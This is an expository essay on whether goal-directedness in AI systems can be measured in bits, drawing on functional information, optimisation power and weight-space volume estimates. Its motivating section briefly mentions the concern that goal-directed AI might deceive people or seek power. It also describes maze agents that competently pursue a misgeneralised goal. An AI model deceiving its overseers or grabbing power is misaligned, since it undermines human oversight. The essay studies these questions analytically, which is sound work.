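# Can goal-directedness in AI systems be measured as information relative to a purpose?

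## What the question asks, and the cases used to test an answer

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised to bring about some outcome. A cat stalking a bird clearly has a lot of it and a falling stone has none, but artificial neural networks are harder to judge. Some steer competently towards outcomes their makers never asked for, while others produce long, fluent output that serves no obvious outcome. The question is whether anyone can measure goal-directedness in such systems in bits, as information relative to a purpose.

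Two bodies of theory make the idea worth trying. Functional information, a measure from the study of complex systems, expresses in bits how rare it is for a randomly chosen configuration to perform a function as well as a given system does. The function has to be specified first, and etiological accounts in the philosophy of biology offer a way to do that from history. On these accounts, a trait's function is its selected effect, meaning what past instances of the trait did that explains why the trait still exists. If the two theories fit together, a system's purpose could be identified from its history, and functional information could then be calculated for that purpose. "Purpose-relative information" is a convenient label, not an established term, for any quantity in bits that has a value only relative to a named purpose.

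### Why a measure would be useful

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that it will pursue goals. The worry is that a system with the wrong goal will gather resources, deceive people or seek power, because these steps help with almost any goal. A system that pursues no goal has no such reason to take them. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for an AI to use unsafe means to reach a distant end. They add that many ethical principles depend on people limiting how far they pursue their goals. It is good to make money, for example, but not by fraud. A developer might therefore want to know how much goal-directedness a system has, not only whether it has any.

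The worry also assumes that the system stays coherent over a long stretch of action, as Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave language models the same tasks repeatedly and split the errors into bias, which recurs in the same direction, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer the models reasoned or acted. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The models they tested date from 2025, so the trend may not hold for current ones. Consistent errors also don't show that a system has a goal, because bias exists only relative to a target answer that the experimenter supplies, and a system can be consistently wrong without pursuing anything, like a clock that runs ten minutes fast.

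No measure of goal-directedness is generally accepted. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that there is "no established methodology" for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. The catalogue *Defining AI Agents* (2026) supports their claim. It divides goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation, and takes its definition of intentionality from Chiappetta and Mahari, who drew it from American case law and philosophical writing on intent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

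### Networks, policies, bits and a mouse

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that strengthens or inhibits what one unit receives from another. The numbers in the units at a given moment are the network's activations. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), the weights usually start at random values, and training then repeatedly makes small changes to them to bring the output closer to what the trainers want. In supervised learning, the trainers supply examples with the right answers, and in reinforcement learning, they supply rewards for certain actions. A number called the loss measures how far off the network is, and training adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers it, according to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Language models learn to predict text in this way,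 and most current ones then go through further stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a network that plays a maze game, the situation is a picture of the maze and the actions are steps up, down, left and right. Networks with different weights can have the same policy, so counting networks and counting policies can give different answers. A utility function scores outcomes by their desirability. It is a hypothesis about what the finished system pursues, unlike the reward used in training, which the trainers choose.

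A bit is a unit of improbability. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit, an event with a one in eight chance carries three, and an event with a one in 1,024 chance carries ten. Each additional bit halves the probability. The number of bits doesn't depend on whether the event matters to anyone.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives an example simple enough to use with every measure that follows. A mouse stands at the centre of a grid, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves towards it and gets it with probability 0.8, or moves away and misses it with probability 0.2. The candidate utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. MacDermott and colleagues devised the example for a measure based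 on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. The example doesn't specify why the mouse moves away from the cheese one time in five. It may have poor eyesight, or it may care only a little about cheese.

### Three senses of "information"

The word "information" covers several different quantities that can be measured in bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, discuss birds that hide food in a forest and store the locations in memory. Rarity, correlation and use are three such quantities, and all of them apply to the birds' memory.

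Rarity is how few configurations would do the job. Presumably very few of the ways a bird's neurons might be wired would lead it back to its food, and the fewer there are, the more bits the working arrangement has. Functional information measures this kind of rarity. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) explains that it exists only in relation to a specific function. For example, an RNA molecule that speeds up one chemical reaction has a positive value for that reaction and zero for many others.

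In the sense of correlation, the bird's memory carries information about where the food lies, because anyone who could read the memory would be less uncertain about the location. Mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, gives the size of that reduction in uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024), information in this sense is symmetrical, so the hiding places carry as much information about the memory as the memory does about them. Almost every physical system carries a great deal of such information. A tree's rings, for example, carry information about its age, though the tree makes no use of it. Mutual information is calculated without reference to a purpose, so by itself it is not purpose-relative. Shannon's theory also contains measures of entropy and surprise that have nothing to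 do with correlation, so the phrase "Shannon information" is ambiguous.

Use concerns what a system needs to succeed. If an experimenter moves the bird to a random forest, its memory no longer matches the hiding places and the bird is more likely to die. Its memory may also match many other facts about the old forest that make no difference to its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the term "semantic information" only for the information a system needs to continue existing, and *The Physics of Life* (2025) uses the term the same way. Information can also serve purposes other than survival. For example, a trader needs information about tomorrow's prices to make money, even if the trader's life doesn't depend on it.

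The term "functional information" can mislead because it refers to rarity in one literature and to use in another. Kolchinsky and Wolpert list it among the terms that other writers have used for semantic information. It is safer to treat statistical, functional and semantic information as separate measures, as van der Wijngaart (2024) does in *Which Structures Carry Information?*. For example, an animal that finds its food by telling left from right needs very little information about its surroundings, but the wiring that lets it do so could be common or rare, depending on how many other wirings would have worked as well.

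### What a workable definition must do

The observer may not pick the purpose freely, because any behaviour perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. Less artificial purposes can also be hard to tell apart. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and the observed moves may fit all three equally well. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness reflects only the fit between a formal model and the system it models. Kolchinsky and Wolpert similarly object that when a theory begins from an assigned goal, the resulting information has meaning for the scientist who imputed the goal, not for the system. The observer probably has to make some choice, but something other than the observer's preference must narrow it down before the score is known.

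Goal-directedness also has to come in degrees. A mouse that moves towards the cheese eight times in ten falls between one that always does and one that moves at random, and a yes-or-no definition would have to put it arbitrarily on one side. The scale needs a zero too, because otherwise every object would count as having goals.

Pursuing a goal is different from being complex or capable. A hurricane, for example, is complex but has no goal. Pursuit is harder to distinguish from capability, because both contribute to success. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal. They tested it by asking language models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only with random error. Most models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was their whole task. They did much worse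 when the estimate was a step towards building a tower, often because they took too few measurements, which suggests that they didn't fully use the ability they had.

The opposite case is a system that tries and fails. Arghal and colleagues had a language model move step by step across a grid. They reconstructed the model's internal map using a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of that share must be coincidence, because an open grid often has two equally good moves out of four and the probe identified only about 70 per cent of cells correctly. Even so, a measure based only on success would have attributed all of these moves to a lack of goal-directedness.

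A definition must be computable for a real network. The model in the grid experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, is small by current standards, but it has about 20 billion weights, and nobody can check every possible combination of their values. Estimates from samples are acceptable if the error is small enough that the result is still meaningful.

Finally, the measure should help to predict behaviour in new situations, which is the main reason for wanting one in AI safety. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) suggests that there is something to predict. Brown and Young trained 108 networks to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, then recorded which object each network reached first in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. Nothing in training had settled how the networks should choose. Brown and Young gave each object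 a single score per network, fitted on part of the data, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. These are toy mazes, and a preference between a red cross and a blue ring is a very simple goal, but an account of goals that could not predict such choices would be of little use for larger systems.

### Eight test cases

Philosophers commonly test a definition on cases people already have judgements about. A definition may contradict one or two of these judgements if there is a good reason to reject them. If it contradicts most of them, it probably defines something else.

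Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone, which has no goals, to show how a formal measure can fail. The stone cannot move, so nothing it could do would bring it closer to the cheese, and a comparison between its actual and best possible behaviour shows no shortfall. They grant that the measure of MacDermott and colleagues may avoid the problem, because it gives a score of zero whenever a system cannot affect the outcome.

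A door key has a purpose, and very few pieces of metal share its shape, but only the person who turns it pursues a goal. The key is therefore a hard case for any definition of goal-directedness that relies on rarity alone.

A thermostat has a little goal-directedness. It switches the heating on or off according to the temperature, so it can bring the room back to the setting after somebody opens a window. It has only one outcome and one means of reaching it, so it has no alternative if the boiler breaks. Dennett was willing to extend the intentional stance even to thermostats. Many people would balk at saying that one has beliefs, but a low score for goal-directedness, above zero, seems right.

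A heart is supposed to pump blood and can fail to do so, which gives it a function in a sense that the rock lacks. Most people would not say that the heart has a goal, but that the animal has goals and the heart serves them. This judgement is less firm than the one about the key, because a heart's rate responds to the body's demands.

A network that only predicts text may be large, capable and extensively trained, but the ordinary judgement is that it has little or no goal-directedness, because it assigns probabilities to the next word and does nothing to make events turn out one way or another. Hägele and colleagues take this view of language models before reinforcement learning, calling them "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". Good prediction alone is no evidence that the network pursues accuracy as a goal, because a system with that goal would also be expected to steer towards text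 that is easy to predict whenever it could.

A maze agent that competently seeks the wrong object still has a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a network in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding mazes where the red line lay across the route, the network went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. If the trainers wanted lines, this is goal misgeneralisation, which is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal other than the one the system was trained for. Colour and shape had always gone together in the training reward, and the outcome would have been hard to guess, since shape tended to matter more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes.

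Suppose that a random-number generator produces exactly the weights of a trained network. This case adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that Swampman raises a central question for AI: whether a system's internal states can represent anything without the right history. For goals, the ordinary judgement is that the chance network is exactly as goal-directed as its trained twin, because it will do the same things in every situation. This is the most disputable of the eight judgements. Etiological accounts imply that the chance network has no functions, and their defenders, who have long known about Swampman, have accepted this consequence or tried to soften it.

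The last case is a language-model agent that receives its goal in a prompt, the text that tells it what to do. One example is GPT-OSS-20B in the grid experiment, which we would ordinarily say pursues the square named in its instructions, though imperfectly. Its performance did not change significantly when Arghal and colleagues rotated or mirrored the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, perhaps because collecting keys usually helps players progress in the games described in its training text. An agent with the same weights but a different prompt would head for a different square, so neither the weights nor their training history is enough to determine the agent's goal.

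## Functional information and how it is calculated

The biologist Jack Szostak introduced functional information in *Nature* in 2003 because existing measures of the information in molecules such as RNA and proteins did not account for what the molecules do. Kolmogorov complexity, for example, depends on how briefly a sequence can be specified, so a strand that repeats one building block scores low and a random-looking strand scores high, even if it is useless. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) explains, many different molecules can sometimes do the same job. Szostak therefore asked how many other molecules of the same size would do it just as well. The fewer there are, the more functional information the molecule has.

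In 2007 Szostak, Robert Hazen, Patrick Griffin and James Carothers extended the measure to any system whose parts can combine in a great many ways. The definition in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* is:

I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

Here x is the function, such as binding to a particular molecule, and Eₓ is the degree of function, a number for how well a configuration performs x. A configuration is one complete arrangement of the parts, for example one particular RNA sequence. F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that reach at least the degree Eₓ. If there are N equally probable configurations and M(Eₓ) of them reach that degree, the formula becomes:

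I(Eₓ) = −log₂ [M(Eₓ) / N]

If some configurations are more probable than others, F is the total probability of those that qualify. The units of Eₓ don't matter, because the formula uses only the ranking of configurations from worst to best.

The lowest possible value is zero bits, for the worst configuration, because every configuration does at least as well. The highest is log₂ N, when a single configuration outperforms all the others. An RNA strand of 100 units, each of four possible kinds, has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so its functional information can't exceed 200 bits for any function. If no configuration can perform the function, M is zero and the value is undefined, however complex the system is, because zero has no logarithm.

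### A fire alarm, random programs and RNA

Hazen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a ten-letter message that has to summon the fire brigade to a house fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. There are 26¹⁰ possible strings, or about 141 trillion. FIREONMAIN would probably work, and so might some misspelt versions. They guess that about 1,000 strings would bring a rapid response to roughly the right place. The functional information is therefore −log₂(1,000/26¹⁰), which is 37 bits. The paper gives "≈ 36 bits", but the error hardly matters, because doubling the guess of 1,000 would also lower the answer by one bit.

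A less demanding function has fewer bits of functional information because more strings achieve it. FIREHELPME might get some response, and if any response is enough, many more strings qualify. Making a message longer does not by itself add functional information. Any message that begins FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST should bring the brigade, whatever follows those 22 letters. Specifying a 100-letter string completely takes 470 bits, but one with this beginning has at most about 103 bits of functional information, because its last 78 letters could be anything.

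Hazen and colleagues could not test how fire brigades respond to trillions of strings, so they used computer programs instead. They worked in Avida, an artificial-life platform in which small programs can copy themselves, mutate and compete. The researchers generated the programs at random rather than evolving them, although Quanta Magazine describes the experiment as a simulation of evolving algorithms. They typically generated ten million programs at a time, each with 100 to 500 instructions of 26 possible kinds, and recorded which logical and arithmetic tasks each program carried out and how often. With roughly a hundred instructions, about one program in a thousand could do at least one task at least once, so this function has about 10 bits of functional information. No program with four instructions or fewer could do any task.

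For programs of 300 instructions, they measured the degree of function as the number of times a program performed one logical operation, "not-and". Functional information increased with that number, but it jumped between 48 and 49 operations and again between 58 and 59 in every repetition of the experiment. They explained the jumps by proposing that the programs fall into separate families that solve the task in different ways. Subtraction, for instance, can take five instructions by one method and ten by an unrelated one. Each family has a maximum number of operations, and none of its programs are counted above that number. When they instead measured function as the number of times the digit 1 appeared in random strings of 100 digits, functional information increased smoothly. They left open whether the jumps are a general feature of functional information or specific to Avida.

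Sample size also limits such an experiment, because the smallest fraction it can observe in a sample of ten million is one in ten million, or about 23 bits. The same limit applies to random samples of neural networks. Carnegie Science's *Complexity* describes a further test in which the researchers took one highly functional program of 300 instructions and tried all 7,500 ways of changing a single instruction. The great majority of the altered programs worked as well as the original and a few worked better, so a program can be very rare without depending on each of its instructions.

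Szostak designed the measure for RNA. *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures* (Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues, 2004) compared eleven distinct RNA structures that bind to GTP, a small molecule found in all cells. A tenfold increase in binding strength required about 10 more bits, a relationship that could not have been derived from the definition. Structures that bind ten times more strongly are therefore about a thousand times rarer among random sequences.

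### What the number depends on

The value of functional information depends on the function x and on the reference distribution, which is the set of possible configurations with their probabilities. In materials science, *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft Matter Systems* (2026) treats function as jointly defined by a material and its use, and measures rarity within "a defined design space". An engineer can usually specify the use and the design space, but both are open to dispute for an animal or a trained network.

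The number of bits assigned to the mouse that goes for the cheese eight times in ten depends heavily on the reference distribution. Suppose that a policy is a single number, the probability of moving towards the cheese, and that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. One fifth of these policies get the cheese at least 80 per cent of the time, so the mouse's policy has about 2.3 bits. If a policy is instead two numbers, one for cheese on the left and one for cheese on the right, and all pairs are equally likely, only 8 per cent of policies average 80 per cent or better, and the same mouse has about 3.6 bits. Under either description, a mouse that tosses a coin has 1 bit and a mouse that always runs away from the cheese has zero, so zero bits doesn't represent aimless behaviour.

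Researchers often have to use a reference set smaller than the full set of possibilities. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) estimates the functional information of a strand that a simulated primitive cell needs to be viable. There were far too many possible strands to check, so the calculation covers only the 160 that had been simulated. The result is 1.34 bits, which corresponds to about two strands in five. In a set of 160, no strand could have scored more than 7.3 bits, however rare it might be among all possible strands.

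Functional information therefore depends on the reference set and is not a property of the object alone. Doubling the reference set by adding useless configurations gives every working configuration one more bit, though none of them has changed. An engineer could learn exactly how an Avida program adds two numbers by taking it apart, but would have to know how the other programs perform to find its functional information.

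### The law of increasing functional information

The measure became much better known when Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, proposed a new law of nature. The law holds that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. Wong and colleagues mean the law to cover stars, minerals and perhaps human culture as well as living things.

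A law this broad needs a broad notion of function, and Wong and colleagues allow a function to be "as general as stability relative to other states". They distinguish selection for static persistence (a mineral that doesn't decay), for dynamic persistence (a star that keeps burning) and for the ability to generate new functions. Sand dunes also count as functional, and their degree of function could be the smallest disturbance that would destroy the pattern. A dune that withstands stronger disturbances than most arrangements of sand then has high functional information. The 2007 paper also treated patterned sand as functional, but took its function to be dissipating the energy of flowing wind or water. The same dune can therefore have two different values of functional information, because no property of the sand determines which function to use.

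Wong and colleagues argue that depending on context does not make functional information subjective, because researchers can specify the function and the environment objectively. They are right that two people who agree on both should calculate the same number. But researchers have to choose the function before they can calculate anything, and the formula provides no basis for that choice.

Part of the law follows from the definition. Functional information never falls as the degree of function rises, so any process that keeps selecting configurations with a higher degree of x will raise the functional information for x. The empirical claim is that nature keeps producing new configurations and selecting among them. Wong and colleagues suggest a test on Saturn's moon Titan, where acetylene might form graphene, a carbon sheet that stores hydrogen and so could help sustain the moon's methane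 atmosphere. NASA's *Dragonfly* mission could look for it. But even if the graphene is there, nobody will be able to count the alternative configurations of Titan's surface. The astrobiologist Sara Walker told Quanta Magazine that she saw no objective way to test the theory. Hazen conceded that functional information is impossible to calculate for most physical objects, even a single living cell. He compared this to the asteroid belt, which spacecraft can navigate even though the asteroids' exact motions can't be calculated. The comparison is generous to the theory, because astronomers can check their approximations against the asteroids' observed positions.

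Biologists objected for other reasons. In a 2024 letter, Root-Bernstein argued that the phrase "selection for" misdescribes natural selection, that complexity evolves like any other trait, and that the law does not account for how common simple organisms are. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues answered in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* (2024) that the first point is a matter of semantics, and that simple systems persist partly because some kinds of evolution, such as that of minerals, have an upper limit. They also denied that their theory involves any agent driving nature towards a goal, and compared information to mass and entropy as quantities that help to describe regularities. Their reply therefore gives no support to reading functional information as a measure of goal-directedness.

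The harshest criticism came from the evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch, whose *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025) accuses the law's proponents of ignoring a century of evolutionary theory and of assuming, against the evidence, that natural selection steadily drives organisms toward greater complexity. Many parasites, for example, have evolved simpler genomes. Cells with nuclei have more elaborate machinery for building proteins than bacteria do, but it is no faster or more accurate. Lynch attributes such additions to weak selection in small populations, where chance can preserve features that bring no benefit. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025), disagrees only with Lynch's claim that few lineages have become more complex, and adds the example of tapeworms, which have lost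 their digestive system.

These examples are strong evidence against a general trend towards complexity, but they don't clearly refute the law. Wong and colleagues had already accepted that an organism may lose some functions while its functional information for a selected function increases, so a tapeworm could become simpler and still fit the law by becoming a better parasite. However, this lets a defender explain away almost any counterexample by choosing the function afterwards. Lynch also complains that the law lacks useful definitions of function and information. This criticism is fair for function but too harsh for information, since the formula is exact once its inputs are fixed.

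Other publications have nevertheless drawn on the law. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* (2025) adopts the phrase "selection for function" but warns that the word "function" may mislead. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* (2026) lists the law among the principles of biology, but describes functional information as a system's ability to maintain its integrity and execute functions. That is a different quantity, because an ability can be both great and common. Kirkus Reviews gave a starred review to Hazen and Wong's book on the law, *Time's Second Arrow* (2026), while Publishers Weekly found the proposal "appealing but underwhelming".

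### The same formula applied to outcomes

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the same formula to express how strongly a mind, or any other optimising process, steers the world towards what it prefers. His version replaces configurations with possible outcomes and ranks them by preference instead of degree of function. It takes the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, weighted by how probable they would be without the optimiser. The optimisation power in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction.

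Without any steering, the mouse would be equally likely to get the cheese or miss it. Getting the cheese therefore counts as 1 bit and missing it as 0, so the mouse averages 0.8 bits per trial, while a mouse that tosses a coin averages 0.5. How the mouse is built and how rare such mice are no longer affect the score. This brings the measure closer to goal-directedness, which concerns producing outcomes, but it also credits the process with everything that contributed to the result. In the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, one commenter imagines a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so gains far more optimisation power than Einstein. Another imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its efforts to ensure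 the coin is gone. Its score is still slightly less than 1 bit, because the chance of the coin not landing heads was already slightly better than even.

The number of bits also doesn't match how difficult people would ordinarily judge a task to be. A third commenter compares two tasks, each with an output of ten million binary digits. The first requires all neighbouring digits to match, so the only solutions are all 1s and all 0s, which gives 9,999,999 bits. The second requires the digits to encode a pleasant song. It seems much harder, but it has far more solutions and therefore fewer bits. Yudkowsky replied that a string of identical digits really would be harder to find for someone who tried random strings and learned only whether each one passed.

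Yudkowsky also saw that the preference ordering needs a justification, which the count of bits does not supply. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, so it shows 30 bits of optimisation relative to a preference for exactly that sequence. He proposes attributing a preference only if this shortens the whole description of what we observe and predict, which gives a rule for when to take the intentional stance. A preference for one random sequence takes as long to state as the sequence, so it saves nothing. A coin that always lands heads doesn't need a preference either, because "it always lands heads" is just as short. However, the test depends on the observer's abilities, because a sufficiently powerful mind, Yudkowsky notes, might predict a human mechanically without mentioning goals.

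### The stone and the key

Without such a rule, a stone can have almost any value. If the function is to fetch the cheese, no stone can do it, so among stones the value is undefined. If the reference set also includes mice, the stone has zero bits. If the function is to fill exactly the hollow that this stone left in the mud, very few stones would do, so the value is high. Likewise, in the digit-counting example, if the digits run from 0 to 9, a string of a hundred 1s has the maximum of about 332 bits for the function of containing many 1s, though nobody would say it pursues them. The measure alone therefore fails on the stone, and counting stability as a function makes the failure worse, because durable stones then score well even without a contrived function.

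A key has a genuine purpose, so admitting only genuine purposes would not solve this problem. Suppose a key has five notches, each cut to one of ten depths, and only one of the 100,000 combinations opens the door. The key then has 16.6 bits of functional information for opening it. If the lock required ten notches, the figure would rise to 33.2 bits and the lock would be harder to pick. The key would be no more goal-directed, because it would still do nothing to get the door open if it broke or somebody changed the lock.

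A low value isn't evidence against a system pursuing a goal either. If the reference set contains only identical working thermostats, each has zero bits for keeping a room at its setting because all the others do it equally well, but each still turns the heating back on when someone opens a window.

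## Functional information of a neural network

To calculate the functional information of a neural network, we first have to decide what counts as a configuration. The obvious choice is a setting of the weights, because training changes only the weights. The alternative is a policy, because goal-directedness concerns what a system does. The two choices have different problems.

### Counting settings of the weights

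For very small networks, the calculation can be done by counting weight settings. In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so a network with n weights has 2ⁿ settings. They estimated how many settings produce each possible number of mistakes on a set of labelled examples, such as images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The number of settings that make at most a given number of mistakes, divided by 2ⁿ, is the fraction needed to calculate functional information.

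Even here, checking every setting is impossible. A network with 100 such weights has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible settings, and a computer that checked one per nanosecond would need more than 10¹³ years. Mele and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which changes a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how common each number of mistakes is. The algorithm is more likely to make changes that lead to rarer results, and it corrects its estimate until every result turns up about equally often.

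A network's functional information depends heavily on the task. In one experiment, networks labelled points from two clouds. When the clouds were far apart, most weight settings labelled either every point correctly or every point wrongly. Flipping the sign of every weight reverses every label, so these two groups are equally large, and perfect labelling has between one and two bits of functional information. When the clouds overlapped, most settings labelled about half the points correctly, and good performance became rare.

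*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (Bernstein and Yue, 2021) defines the same quantity under another name. For a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, it defines the information content of the solutions to a training set as ln(1/P), where P is the probability that randomly chosen weights label the whole training set without error. If K of N equally probable settings succeed, this equals ln(N/K), which is functional information with a natural logarithm instead of base 2. The function is labelling the training examples, the degree of function is the number of correct labels, and the reference distribution is the distribution of the random weights. The result is in nats, and dividing it by ln 2, about 0.69, converts it to bits.

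Bernstein and Yue describe two extremes. At one, random networks treat the examples as unrelated. Each label has an even chance of being right, independently of the others, so n examples have an information content of exactly n bits, and a network can fit them only by memorising them. At the other extreme, random networks give the same answer to all members of one class and the opposite answer to all members of the other. Half of these networks label every example correctly, so the information content is one bit however many examples there are.

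The number helps to predict how well a network will do on new examples. Bernstein and Yue use a theorem from earlier work to bound the average error rate of the networks that fit n training examples. The rate is at most (I + ln(2n/δ))/(n − 1), where I is the information content in nats and δ is the small probability that the training set is so unrepresentative that the bound fails. With 10,001 examples, 1,000 nats and a δ of 0.01, the average error is at most about 10 per cent. Bernstein and Yue also computed the bound for labels assigned by coin flips, which a network can only memorise. As expected, it was worse than chance.

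However, all networks that fit the training set have the same functional information for doing so, and they can behave very differently on new inputs. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared typical networks that fit a set of images with networks trained on the same images by gradient descent, the usual method of lowering the loss in small steps. With 30 images of handwritten digits, a typical fitting network labelled 28.5 per cent of new images correctly and a trained one 58.7 per cent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) found that randomly weighted networks that fit the training set are hundreds of orders of magnitude more likely to label new inputs in some ways than in others. Functional information measured on the training set therefore doesn't determine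 how a network will act in new situations, which a measure of goals should help to predict.

### The region around a trained network

A stricter function is to behave almost exactly like one particular trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate how much of the space of possible weights, which has one dimension per weight, gives this behavior. They move the trained weights in a random direction until the network's output differs too much from the original. They measure the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two networks assign the same probabilities to every possible next word and grows as their predictions diverge. Their usual limit is an average of 0.01 nats over a sample of inputs. The distance moved is the radius, in that direction, of the region where networks behave almost exactly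 like the original.

Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the region's volume, which in n dimensions is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the radius. With 31 million weights, a radius that is one per cent longer contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the average. The longest radius in the sample therefore determines almost the whole estimate, and the sample will nearly always have missed much longer ones. To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample more often from directions in which the output is likely to change slowly, which they identify from statistics that the training algorithm already keeps. They then correct the average for this uneven sampling.

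The plain volume can be infinite, because some weights, such as those attached to a pixel that is always blank, don't affect the network's output on any test input. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each part of the region by the probability that the network's random starting weights would fall there. The weighted volume is the probability that a network would behave like the trained one before any training.

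For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate this chance at about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸), a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Each factor of ten adds log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the total is about 1.2 billion bits, or some 39 bits per weight. A random-number generator would have roughly the same chance of producing a working copy of Pythia. That copy would have the same functional information as the trained original, because the formula does not depend on how the weights were produced. This agrees with the ordinary judgement that the two are equally goal-directed.

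The 1.2 billion bits are an upper bound on the functional information, because the sampling almost always underestimates the region's volume, and a smaller volume gives more bits. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most one in 10^m.

The method also counts only networks that can be reached from the original in a straight line without leaving the region, whereas functional information requires the fraction of all possible networks that behave this way, wherever they lie. For example, reordering the units in a layer along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Counting every possible order of a 1,024-unit layer would lower the score by about 8,800 bits. This is negligible compared with a billion bits, but there may be far more equivalent networks of less obvious kinds.

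Finally, predicting text about as well as Pythia is easier than matching its predictions. A network that did equally well with different mistakes, or did better, would still perform the function of predicting text. That function should therefore have fewer bits than the function of behaving like Pythia.

Research on memorisation suggests that the true values are still large. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites lower estimates of about 2 bits per weight for facts that a model saw a thousand times in training and 1 bit for facts that it saw a hundred times. These figures set a rough minimum for functional information. Each setting of the weights can reproduce only one string of data, so the chance that random weights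 reproduce a given string of k bits, averaged over all such strings, is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. Reproducing k random bits therefore typically has at least about k bits of functional information. At 3.6 bits per weight, a network of Pythia's size that had filled its memory with random data would have at least about 110 million bits of functional information for reproducing that data.

### The local learning coefficient

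The number of bits also depends on how close a match we demand. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider the settings near a trained network whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum. The number of bits needed to specify this set is minus the base-2 logarithm of its share of the surrounding volume, which is functional information restricted to one neighbourhood. They object that this number depends on ε and "has no intrinsic meaning", so they measure how quickly it grows as ε shrinks. For small ε the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient, so halving the tolerance adds about λ bits.

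Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss within the tolerance ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1 and halving the tolerance adds one bit. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂⁴, it stays at zero when one weight is zero and the other varies. Many more settings then have a very low loss, λ is ¼, and halving the tolerance adds a quarter of a bit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accordingly describes networks with a small λ as having low effective complexity.

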